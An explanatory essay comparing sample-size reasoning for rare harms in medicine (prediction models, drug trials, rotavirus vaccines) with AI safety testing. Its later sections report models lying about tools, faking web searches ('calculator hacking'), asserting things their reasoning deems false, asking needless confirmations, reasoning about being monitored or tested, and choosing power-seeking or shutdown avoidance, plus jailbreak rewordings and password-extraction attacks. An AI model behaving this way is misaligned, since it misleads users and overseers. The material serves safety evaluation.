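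Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, show that a single small validation study can make a perfectly calibrated model look badly wrong. They took a model that predicts which adults in hospital with covid-19 will get worse, assumed that its predictions were exactly right, and simulated 100 validation studies. Each had 100 patients, about 43 of whom got worse. For patients with a predicted risk of 90%, estimates of the actual risk ranged from about 60% to 100% across the studies.

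Riley and colleagues therefore decide how narrow the 95% confidence interval should be for each measure, then work back to the number of patients. For the covid-19 model they got these figures:

| Measure | Target width of the interval | Patients | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed events divided by predicted events | 0.22 | 423 | 182 |
| Calibration slope (below 1 if predictions are too extreme) | 0.3 | 949 | 408 |
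| c statistic | 0.1 | 347 | 149 |
| Standardised net benefit, treating above 10% risk | 0.2 | 38 | 16 |
| Standardised net benefit, treating above 30% risk | 0.2 | 407 | 175 |

A study that must answer all of these questions needs the largest number, 949. A team that only wanted the net benefit at the 10% threshold could stop at 38. The purpose determines the amount of data, as it does under the GDPR, but here researchers can calculate it.

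The number of events matters more than the number of patients. For the ratio in the first row of the table, Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, give the standard error of the logarithm as

√((1 − *φ*) / (*Nφ*))

where *N* is the number of patients and *φ* is the share who have the event, so *Nφ* is the number of events. When events are rare, 1 − *φ* is almost 1 and the number of events determines the precision. With 100 events among 1,000 patients, the upper end of the interval is about 20% above the estimate. With 100 events among 100,000 patients it is about 22% above, so the second study is slightly less precise despite its 99,000 extra patients.

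An older rule of thumb is to include at least 100 patients with the event and 100 without, or 200 of each for a calibration curve. For the covid-19 model, 100 events means about 233 patients. At that size, the simulated curves differed by 20 to 25 percentage points over most of their range, compared with 5 to 15 points at 949 patients. Riley and colleagues object that the rule ignores the model and the setting, so it can lead to samples that are too large as well as too small.

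### Two models that met fewer events than planned

eFalls is a model that uses family doctors' records to predict whether someone aged 65 or over will go to hospital with a fall or fracture within a year. Archer, Relton and colleagues (2024), in *Development and external validation of the eFalls tool*, calculated that they needed at least 10,882 people to validate it, of whom 523 would have such a fall. They had far more, with 81,685 people and 2,389 events in and around the English city of Bradford.

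The team was lucky to have a surplus, because only 2.9% of the people in Bradford had a fall or fracture, compared with 4.9% in Wales, where the team had developed the model. A sample of 10,882 people from Bradford would have contained about 318 events instead of 523, and reaching 523 would have taken about 17,900 people.

The model also performed differently in Bradford. It ranked people by risk better than it had in Wales, with a c statistic of 0.82 compared with 0.72, but it overestimated their risks. The odds of a fall were on average less than half of what it predicted. Researchers who checked only the ranking would have missed the overestimation. Archer and colleagues adjusted the predictions to the new population, which made the model more useful.

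STRATIFY is a set of models for people who might take drugs for high blood pressure. One predicts a person's ten-year risk of syncope (fainting) that leads to hospital admission or death. Koshiaris, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting hypotension, syncope, and fracture risk in patients indicated for antihypertensive treatment*, calculated that validating this model would take about 8,000 people with at least 400 events. That implies an event rate of 5%, but only 2.2% of the people in the validation data had an event during follow-up. At that rate, 8,000 people would have had about 177 events. The discrepancy didn't affect their validation because they had data on 3.8 million people.

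The covid-19, syncope and eFalls models needed between 400 and 523 events, but the number of people they needed ranged from 949 to 10,882. The number of events needed also varies, depending on how precise the estimate must be. Koshiaris and colleagues wanted an interval of 0.2 for the calibration slope, while Riley and colleagues wanted 0.3. At a width of 0.2, the covid-19 model would have needed 918 events.

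### Rare harms from medicines

Drug regulators accept surprisingly small samples. For drugs meant for long-term use against conditions that aren't life-threatening, ICH's international guideline *Population Exposure* (1995) recommends that about 1,500 people take the drug before approval, including 300 to 600 for six months and 100 for a year. If none of those 100 has a serious reaction, then according to the guideline it is reasonably certain that the yearly risk is no more than 3%, which matches the rule of three.

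The guideline states that trials before approval are not expected to characterise harms that affect fewer than one patient in 1,000. If a drug seriously harms one person in 10,000, a trial of 1,500 people has about a 14% chance of including at least one case. ICH asks for more people when there is a particular reason to worry, for example if a similar drug has caused a specific serious harm, or if healthy people will take the drug and few of them will benefit.

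In *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026) counted how many people had taken each of 498 new medicines before the EU approved them between 2011 and 2023. The median was 333 for medicines for rare diseases and 1,787 for the others. Vaccines, which mostly go to healthy people, had a median of 9,772. Only 54% of the ordinary medicines for long-term use were shown to meet the six-month standard, but actual compliance was probably higher, because the public documents didn't give a usable figure for most of the rest.

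Regulators make up for small trials by watching medicines after approval, and 82% of the 498 came with plans for extra safety monitoring. Only one of them later left the market for safety reasons. This was Picato, a gel for a skin condition, which turned out to be associated with skin cancer. Before its approval in 2012, 1,165 people had used it, none for more than three days according to the public report. Following those people for longer would probably have revealed more than treating thousands of others for three days.

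### The rotavirus vaccines

The best-known harm that trials missed came from RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. US regulators approved it in August 1998. According to *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, a history by the CDC, the US public health agency, trials of several candidate rotavirus vaccines had produced five cases of intussusception, in which the bowel folds into itself, among 10,054 vaccinated infants and one among 4,633 infants on placebo. The difference was not statistically significant, but the vaccine's leaflet listed the condition as a possible side effect.

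By July 1999, a national reporting system had received reports of 15 vaccinated infants with the condition. CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation* records that the agency told doctors to postpone using the vaccine. The manufacturer withdrew it in October. Investigators later estimated that the vaccine caused one or two extra cases per 10,000 infants. Only about 7,000 infants had received RotaShield itself before approval, so we would expect about one extra case among them. Two to four of the 7,000 would have developed the condition in their first year anyway, which made an extra case very hard to notice.

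Merck was developing another rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, at the time, and had to show that it didn't carry the same risk. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008), written mostly by Merck employees, describes the resulting trial, which enrolled about 70,000 infants in 11 countries. Intussusception is so rare that the researchers expected only about eight cases in the weeks after a dose among the first 60,000 infants.

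The trial had one rule for stopping if the vaccine looked dangerous and another for stopping once it looked safe enough. A committee that didn't know which infants had received the vaccine decided whether each reported illness was intussusception. An independent board then looked up which group the infant was in, and could recommend ending the trial if too many cases were in the vaccine group. Otherwise the trial would enroll 60,000 infants, then 10,000 more at a time, up to 100,000, until the 95% confidence interval ruled out more than a tenfold increase in risk.

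The trial needed one extra group of 10,000 infants. Six vaccinated infants and five on placebo developed the condition within 42 days of a dose. A fixed-size trial would have needed about 85,000 infants. In Merck's simulations, a harmless vaccine had a 94% chance of passing, and one with RotaShield's risks had at least an 85% chance of stopping the trial early.

A trial that rules out a tenfold increase in risk can still miss a smaller one. Heyse and colleagues wrote in 2008 that monitoring since approval had confirmed that RotaTeq had no link to intussusception. *Intussusception risk after rotavirus vaccination in U.S. infants* (2014) then examined 507,874 first doses and found about 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 infants, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 3.2. At that rate, there would have been about 0.5 extra cases among the roughly 35,000 infants who received the vaccine in Merck's trial.

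The 2014 study drew its large sample from three health plans without pooling half a million medical files. The plans were part of a US Food and Drug Administration monitoring programme, the forerunner of Sentinel. The Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Works* explains that each organisation keeps its own records, runs the analysis itself and returns results without identifying details. The Sentinel Initiative applies HIPAA's minimum necessary standard, and its partners send information on individuals only when a question requires it. The rotavirus study used diagnosis and procedure codes to find possible cases, and reviewers then checked medical records to confirm them.

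### Too few patients and too many

A study that is too small raises an ethical problem because patients accept a risk, or lose some privacy, for a result that can't settle the question and may mislead doctors about a model or a drug. In a study that is too large, the last patients take the same risk after the researchers already know enough. If the treatment works, patients on placebo also go without it for longer than necessary.

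Precision improves slowly as patients are added, so an oversized study may gain very little. For the covid-19 model, the spread of the calibration curves would be about 5 to 15 percentage points with 949 patients and about 5 to 10 with 2,137. Riley and colleagues think such an increase in patients would be hard to justify.

Researchers who use existing records are less strict about limiting sample size. Archer and colleagues used 7.5 times as many people as their calculation required, and Koshiaris and colleagues used about 475 times as many. Because the records already existed and were anonymised, adding more cost little and put nobody's health at risk. The extra people also let both teams check how well the models worked across medical practices and patient groups. A supporter of data minimisation could still question whether those checks needed 3.8 million people.

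Sadatsafavi and colleagues offer a way to set a ceiling as well as a floor. They choose the number of patients *N* that maximises

*M* × *V*(*N*) − *W* × *N*

where *M* is the number of times doctors will make the decision, *V*(*N*) is the expected gain per decision from a study of that size, and *W* is the cost of each extra patient. Suppose that doubling a study from 1,000 to 2,000 patients leads to one more correctly treated patient per 100,000 decisions, and that researchers value the burden on each participant at a twentieth of a correctly treated patient. If doctors will use the model 10 million times, the larger study gains 100 and costs 50. If they will use it a million times, it gains 10 and still costs 50.

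*W* can include a loss of privacy, although someone has to decide how to value that loss. For a chatbot with a billion conversations a day, *M* is so large that the formula could justify an enormous sample unless *W* is high too.

### Collecting cases in stages

Both eFalls and STRATIFY recorded fewer events than their planners had assumed. A team without surplus records can guard against such a shortfall by collecting data in batches, calculating the confidence interval after each one and stopping when it is narrow enough. This fits data minimisation well, because the team fixes its purpose and stopping rule beforehand and can then show why it needed each batch.

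Researchers have worked out similar procedures for building models. *Adaptive sample size determination for the development of clinical prediction models* proposes monitoring a model's performance as data arrive. Its stopping rules led to much larger samples than an old rule of thumb of ten events per predictor, and slightly larger ones than a sample size calculation fixed in advance. So collecting in stages doesn't always save data, but it can correct an initial guess that was too high or too low. *External validation of machine learning models* proposes a way to decide during a study when to stop developing a model, so that enough of the planned participants remain to validate it.

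A tester measuring an AI's failure rate could stop after about 100 failures, whatever the rate turns out to be. If the model fails once in 1,000 conversations, the test ends after about 100,000 conversations. A tester who had expected one failure in 100,000 and committed to 10 million conversations in advance would have run about 9.9 million more than necessary. The tester also needs a rule for when to stop if no failures appear, such as a maximum number of conversations.

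The stopping rule has to suit rare events. A common textbook formula for a confidence interval gives a width of zero when no failure has occurred, so a tester who used it would stop after a first batch with no failures. Testing in stages also makes the length and cost of a study unpredictable, as Heyse and colleagues point out. A tester using private records would need permission for the maximum number, even if the test ends up using far fewer.

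### What carries over to AI testing

AI testers can adopt much of this directly. They can choose the precision they need before they collect data, count failures instead of conversations, and calculate a separate sample size for each question. Merck's division of labour would also suit them, with graders who don't know which model wrote an answer and an independent board that can stop a release.

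The numbers from medicine apply less well to AI testing. A developer might build a monitor that estimates each conversation's probability of harm. If checking its calibration took 400 failures, as in the STRATIFY example, and the failure occurred once in 100,000 conversations, the developer would need 40 million conversations. Most safety tests only need to estimate one overall failure rate, which takes fewer failures.

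Medical populations are also easier to define than the uses of a chatbot, which keep growing as people find new ones. Merck's trial gave infants their first dose between 6 and 12 weeks of age, and vaccinated infants elsewhere will be about the same age. But medical populations can still vary from place to place, and eFalls overestimated risks when researchers moved it from Wales to Bradford.

A more serious difference is that many people try to make chatbots give dangerous answers and tell others which wording works, whereas nobody tries to make a vaccine cause a bowel obstruction. Suppose such a wording occurs in one conversation in 10 million before someone posts it online and one in 10,000 a week later. The rate of failures from that wording would rise a thousandfold, although the model hasn't changed. Cases of intussusception don't spread this way, so Merck's statisticians could reasonably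 treat them as independent.

Merck's researchers also knew what happened to their patients, because they contacted families 7, 14 and 42 days after each dose and completed the safety follow-up for more than 99.9% of the infants. A developer can see what a chatbot wrote, but usually can't see whether the user acted on it. Studies based on medical records have a milder form of this problem. Archer and colleagues, for example, had to assume that anyone without a recorded fall or fracture hadn't had one.

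The researchers who enrolled 70,000 infants also knew what to look for, because RotaShield had already shown which harm to count and when it was likely to appear. Without that warning, they would have had no reason to enrol so many. AI developers are in a similar position with a failure they have seen in an earlier model, such as calculator hacking. But they can't define the event for a failure that nobody has thought of, so they can't calculate how many events they need.

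Medicine leaves many unknown harms to monitoring after approval. Monitoring a chatbot could in principle give warnings much faster than monitoring a vaccine. The 2014 rotavirus study drew on more than seven years of records to reach 507,874 first doses, while a chatbot with a billion conversations a day reaches that number in about 44 seconds. But monitoring finds a harm only after it has affected someone. Doctors stopped using RotaShield after 15 reports of intussusception, and most infants with that condition recover if they are treated promptly. If a chatbot helps someone release a dangerous pathogen, the first report may come too late.

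## Whether a small test can forecast a rare failure

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, try to detect the risk of rare failures earlier than monitoring can. They use a small test before release to measure how close the model comes to failing.

A single answer doesn't show how likely a model is to comply if it gets the same query again. A model may refuse two queries in a test, although it would comply with one of them once in 100 attempts and with the other once in a billion. Jones and colleagues use the term "elicitation probability" for the chance that a fixed query produces the target behaviour in any one answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* tested five fairly small models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 random answers to each request, it had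 complied at least once with 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

### From elicitation probabilities to a forecast

The tester needs a target behaviour and a sample of the queries that the model will meet in use. The method then has five steps:

1. Estimate each query's elicitation probability, *p*.
2. Convert it to a score, *s* = −log(−log *p*), using natural logarithms. The score rises with *p* but has no upper or lower limit, so a forecast can never imply a probability above 100%.
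3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate each one's survival probability, which is the share of all queries that would score higher. In a test of 999 queries, this is 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 1 in 100 for the tenth highest.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of these survival probabilities, plotted against the scores.
5. Extend the line to rarer queries.

If *S*(*s*) is the survival probability at score *s*, the line is

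log *S*(*s*) = *as* + *b*

where *a* is negative because higher scores are rarer. Let *Q*(*n*) be the score that one query in *n* exceeds. Its survival probability is 1/*n* by definition, so

log(1/*n*) = *aQ*(*n*) + *b*

The left side equals −log *n*. Solving for *Q*(*n*) gives the forecast:

*Q*(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*

The corresponding elicitation probability is e^(−e^(−*Q*)). On such a line, −log *p* shrinks by the same proportion each time queries become ten times rarer.

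For example, suppose that the tenth-highest elicitation probability among 999 queries is 0.000001, the highest is 0.0001, and the eight between them fall on the line. Then *a* is about −5.7, *b* is about −19.5, and −log *p* falls by a third with each tenfold step:

| How rare the query is | −log *p* | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 0.01% |
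| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1.7% |

With one answer per query, this test would almost certainly have shown no failures. But if the forecast is right, a billion queries a day would include about 10,000 that each had at least a 1.7% chance of producing a failure, and those alone would cause more than 160 failures a day. Anyone who found one of these queries could send it about 41 times for an even chance of getting a failure.

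Theory gives some reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, extreme value theory predicts that the highest of many random values will tend towards one of three distributions. One of these is the Gumbel distribution, in which the logarithm of the probability of exceeding a score is nearly linear at high scores. Jones and colleagues expect elicitation scores to follow it partly by analogy with the regular way that language models' errors shrink as training grows. The analogy is loose, so the case for a straight line rests mainly on experiments.

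### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiments, a version of Claude with few safeguards wrote about 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Each query was meant to elicit one piece of hazardous information. Jones and colleagues measured how likely four Claude models were to reveal that information. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of the queries and compared them with the results for 10,000 to 90,000 others. As a baseline, they also made forecasts with the log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the test scores rather than only the top ten.

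They made three kinds of forecast. The errors below are averages on a logarithmic scale, converted to factors:

| Quantity forecast | Error with the top-ten line | Error with the log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among the later queries | factor of 50 | factor of 240 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | factor of 6 | factor of 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one failure, with one answer per query | factor of 20 | factor of 330 |

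For the highest elicitation probability, the top-ten forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

The typical error was a factor of 50, although 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 2,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were so small that even these errors came to less than two percentage points. Larger tests reduced the typical error, from a factor of about 100 with 100 queries to about 20 with 1,000.

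Most of these forecasts concerned one exact sentence, although a model can reveal the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers repeatedly and counted any that contained a key term. Their forecasts for up to 10,000 queries were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with about 3 when they assumed that the highest probability in the test would remain the highest. When no test query had at least a 50% chance of producing a key term but a later one did, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time.

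The method also worked without hostile users. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different instructions, like those companies write when they build a model into a product, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. When they combined ten questions into one measure, the two methods did about equally well. A model's choice between two written options may differ from what it would do as an agent.

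The forecasts covered at most about 1,000 times as many queries as the test contained. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation. That seems optimistic, because going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extending the line across six tenfold steps, twice as many as in any of their experiments.

### Ten points, missing queries and users who adapt

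Extending a line that far magnifies any error in its slope. In the worked example, −log *p* fell by 33% per tenfold step. Had it fallen by 25% or 40%, the forecast for the 1-in-100,000 query would have been 0.6% or 3.6%, which is not a large difference. But the forecast of how rare a query must be to have an even chance of producing the behaviour varies much more, from one in 120 million at 40% to one in 2.4 billion at 33% and one in a trillion at 25%. Errors of this size are normal with ten random scores. Even if the true line is straight, the best estimate of its slope is typically off by about a third.

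Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analysed these errors mathematically and found that fitting ten points this way tends to make forecasts too high. When the tail is straight and the forecast covers 100 times as many queries as the test, the average forecast matches the correct value for 460 times as many queries as the test. This probably helps explain why about two-thirds of Jones and colleagues' forecasts of the highest probability were too high.

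On real users' prompts, however, the forecasts were too low. Schwarzer and Niekum used prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, to forecast how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. Their forecasts underestimated the worst case for all eleven models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts for 2,050 others was too low by a factor of about 60. They had fitted the line to the top 50 scores, so using only ten does not explain the error.

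Forecasts can be this low when the test lacks a rare kind of query. Schwarzer and Niekum built a game in which a model must keep a password secret. Nearly all the prompts were moderately difficult attempts to extract it, but 0.32% contained text that an algorithm had optimised against the model. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of including none of the optimised ones, while a later set of 891 has a 94% chance of including at least one. If the test includes none, the line describes only the ordinary attempts. Fitting a different curve or using more of the top scores would not help, because the test contains no information about the optimised prompts.

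Jones and colleagues largely avoided this problem by drawing the test queries and the later ones from the same generated set. They acknowledge that a test may still be too small to reveal the tail, and that they did not study changes in what users ask. When Schwarzer and Niekum took the test prompts only from the mildest group and the later prompts from the other groups, the squared forecast error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. They also proved that two sources of queries can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still differ greatly in their worst cases. In their proof, about two unusual queries in the whole deployment are enough to cause this difference.

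Real attackers change their approach as they learn, unlike the simulated ones in Jones and colleagues' experiments. Even small changes to a request can greatly raise its chance of getting a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, a separate model reworded each harmful request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. One request had about a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer from the model Phi-4, but its most successful rewording had a 19% chance. A forecast based only on the original wordings would therefore apply only to people who give up after one refusal.

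Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that its worst cases become easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test and a simulated deployment, then trained the model to reduce the forecast's error. In the password game, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks far less likely. But in a version without the rule that training may only push risk scores down, the model became more predictable by becoming less safe, and the highest chance of a leak rose from 11% to over 50%. The training also needs deployment-sized sets of prompts, so it is better suited to a developer who will make many forecasts than to an outsider with little data.

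For now, a high forecast is a good reason to investigate a model or delay its release, even if the test found no failures. A low forecast is much weaker evidence that the model is safe, since the test may be missing the dangerous queries. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers continue to track the highest elicitation probability after release. This would include new kinds of query as users invent them, and could still give a warning before the first failure.

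### Fewer queries but many more answers

If the queries come from users, forecasting from 1,000 of them exposes far fewer people's words than testing 100,000. But measuring the probability that each query elicits the failure can take a lot of computing.

A tester who can see output probabilities can calculate the chance of a fixed sentence in one run of the model. A tester who sees only text has to sample many answers. Estimating an elicitation probability of 0.0001 to within about 10% takes around a million answers, and a probability of 0.000001 takes 100 million. In their more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers per query, so a forecast from 1,000 queries used at least 100,000 answers, though it covered deployments of no more than 10,000 queries. They suggest sampling less from queries that are unlikely to end up in the top ten.

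Repeated sampling also makes the grader's accuracy more important. If a grader wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers, a query that never fails will appear to have an elicitation probability of 0.001, ten times the highest true value in the worked example. False alarms would then determine most of the line.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses importance sampling to reduce the number of answers needed. It draws harmful answers from an unsafe version of the model, created by steering the model's activations. This method can measure a probability of about 0.0001 with 500 answers and doesn't rely on one fixed sentence, but the tester needs the model's weights.

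The researchers then used these measurements to make forecasts and found that 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests predicted the worst-case risk in the other 70% well. This was an easy test because the larger group was only 2.3 times the size of the smaller one, and because the split was random, so nearly every request in the larger group had a rewording in the smaller one.

### Estimating how often a rare output occurs

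Wu and Hilton studied a related problem before Jones and colleagues did, in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They asked how often a particular word would be a model's most likely output when the inputs are drawn at random with exactly known probabilities. They used very small models, with one to four layers, and words that were the most likely output for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. Each estimation method could run the model 65,536 times, while Wu and Hilton ran it about 4.3 billion times to find the true rates.

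Wu and Hilton compared importance sampling, which requires the tester to find inputs that make the model produce a particular word, with activation extrapolation, which doesn't. One version of extrapolation splits the model's activations on each input into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, which can turn 65,536 real examples into about four billion artificial ones. Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation, and both were more accurate than ordinary sampling. They still saw promise in extrapolation because it might work when nobody can find an input that causes the failure.

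Later work has made importance sampling look less dependable for the rarest outputs. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that the search often finds no suitable input, so the estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted all their estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, which a real tester wouldn't know. The recombination method instead tends to overestimate rare events, because it wrongly assumes that the two parts of an activation are independent.

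When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates similarly, their method was more accurate than the older recombination method on two of three small models and about equal on the third. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the older method could do better because its errors tended to be overestimates. A tester worried about a catastrophe might reasonably prefer the older method, even where it is less accurate.

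Researchers have since estimated the probability of rare events in much larger models. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 using only their answers, with no output probabilities or internal signals. They estimated the probability of extremely long answers, which waste computing power, from as few as 200 evaluations.

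The method divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. To estimate the chance of a one-in-a-million answer length, a tester could keep the 10% of prompts with the longest answers, make small changes to them to get new prompts with answers at least as long, and repeat. Six steps, each with a probability of one in ten, give a probability of one in a million. The tester can tell which prompts are getting closer to the target because length varies by degree. A refusal doesn't show how close a prompt is unless the tester also measures the elicitation probability, which again requires repeated sampling.

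Eshra and colleagues also needed a source of prompts with known probabilities, so they used another model's vocabulary to convert random numbers into strings of tokens, the word fragments that models read. The estimates varied considerably depending on which model supplied the vocabulary. They present the estimates as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as a measure of how often the behaviour will occur in real use.

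## Whether public conversations can stand in for private ones

To estimate how often a new model will fail in ordinary use, a tester needs conversations like the ones it will have. The developer of a popular chatbot already has millions of these from its earlier models. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tested a method called deployment simulation, in which a new model answers messages that people sent to an old one. Outsiders don't have those messages, so the researchers also tried the method on public conversations. Together, the experiments show roughly how much accuracy a tester loses without private data.

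### How deployment simulation works

The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations and strip out identifying details. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Have a grader label every reply for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share it flags is the forecast.
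5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare.

The new model writes only one reply per conversation, and the old model wrote any earlier ones. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns, though they tried this only in preliminary experiments.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of three earlier models. The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, checked for 20 categories of failure. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as help with violent crime, and most of the others were kinds of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a search.

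The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones after the release. Nobody on the team had yet looked at the real rates, so the new forecasts were a fair test of the method, but they came too late to inform the release decision.

### What the forecasts got right and wrong

Developers often test a new model on hard prompts, which are real conversations chosen because earlier models misbehaved in them. Williams and colleagues compared this method with the simulation on nine kinds of disallowed content across three releases. When a failure rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, and the hard prompts did so in 7. With smaller changes included, the simulation was correct in 20 of 27 cases and the hard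 prompts in 16.

Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. None of the models produced any in response to the hard prompts, so that test predicted no change, but the rate in real use varied between about 0.1 and 4.6 per 100,000 replies.

The forecasts of exact rates were less consistent. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
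|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts. But many failure rates barely change from one model to the next, so a developer could also do well by assuming that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than this assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, and its average score was no better (*p* = 0.66). It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. A developer can't use this pattern to choose a method for each category, because it learns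 which rates changed a lot only after the release.

The comparison with hard prompts also became less certain. After looking at the results, Williams and colleagues found a mistake that had made the hard prompts' estimates of GPT-5.4's rates look worse than they were. Correcting it reduced the simulation's advantage on those rates from 8 of 9 categories to 6 of 9, and they no longer treat that advantage as a confirmed prediction.

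The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, the fake web searches that began with GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted that it would become much rarer, but it became three times as common, reaching 21 times the forecast rate. If the team replayed about 200,000 conversations, the forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 came from three or four replies that the grader flagged. Chance doesn't explain the error, though, because the true rate would have produced about 70.

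To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The rates still differed from those in real use, even though the users' messages now came from that use. Most of the largest errors therefore came from the simulated environment, probably because the team ran the model through different software from that used to serve users. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict what users will ask.

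OpenAI seems to have made progress. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, gives a median error of 1.2 when GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations. But OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5. A developer that keeps improving its method may never finish the fifth step, the one that lets outsiders judge the forecasts.

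### How rare a failure the simulation can find

The automated audit can find failures that nobody thought to look for. Williams and colleagues report that an audit of simulated conversations would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. They call this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour.

An audit of about 700,000 real conversations after GPT-5.4's release found no new kind of misalignment. This puts an upper limit of about 2.9 per 100,000 conversations on the rate of any behaviour the audit missed, assuming that it would detect any behaviour that appeared at least ten times and allowing for up to ten unknown kinds. A behaviour at that rate would appear 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The rule of three would give a limit about a seventh as high, but it assumes that one example is enough to identify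 a new failure.

Testers could miss even a known failure that occurs at OpenAI's floor of one in 200,000 messages. A sample of 200,000 messages would contain one such failure on average, but would have a 37% chance of containing none. Williams and colleagues suggest that stratified sampling could find rarer failures, but it would not find ones that depend on a new model's new abilities if no user of the old model had reason to ask for those abilities.

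### Whether models notice the simulation

Replaying real conversations largely avoids the problem of evaluation awareness, at least in chat. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 produce replies in real use, in simulation and in conventional tests. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 then looked for signs of awareness:

| Sign of awareness | Real use | Simulation | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model, when asked, classifies the conversation as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
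| The model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |
| The model reasons that someone is testing its alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% to 26.8% |

The copies seemed to identify conventional tests by obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations they misclassified as tests came mostly from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

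Agents are harder to simulate. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, each of which reads or changes files and other systems. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so OpenAI had another model simulate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's own employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. A judge saw a real and a simulated session side by side and had to say which was real. At first, it mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulating model could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

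Using more private material made this test more realistic. A company could copy its employees' code and sessions for such a test much more easily than its customers', but OpenAI warns that results from internal use don't directly measure safety in external use.

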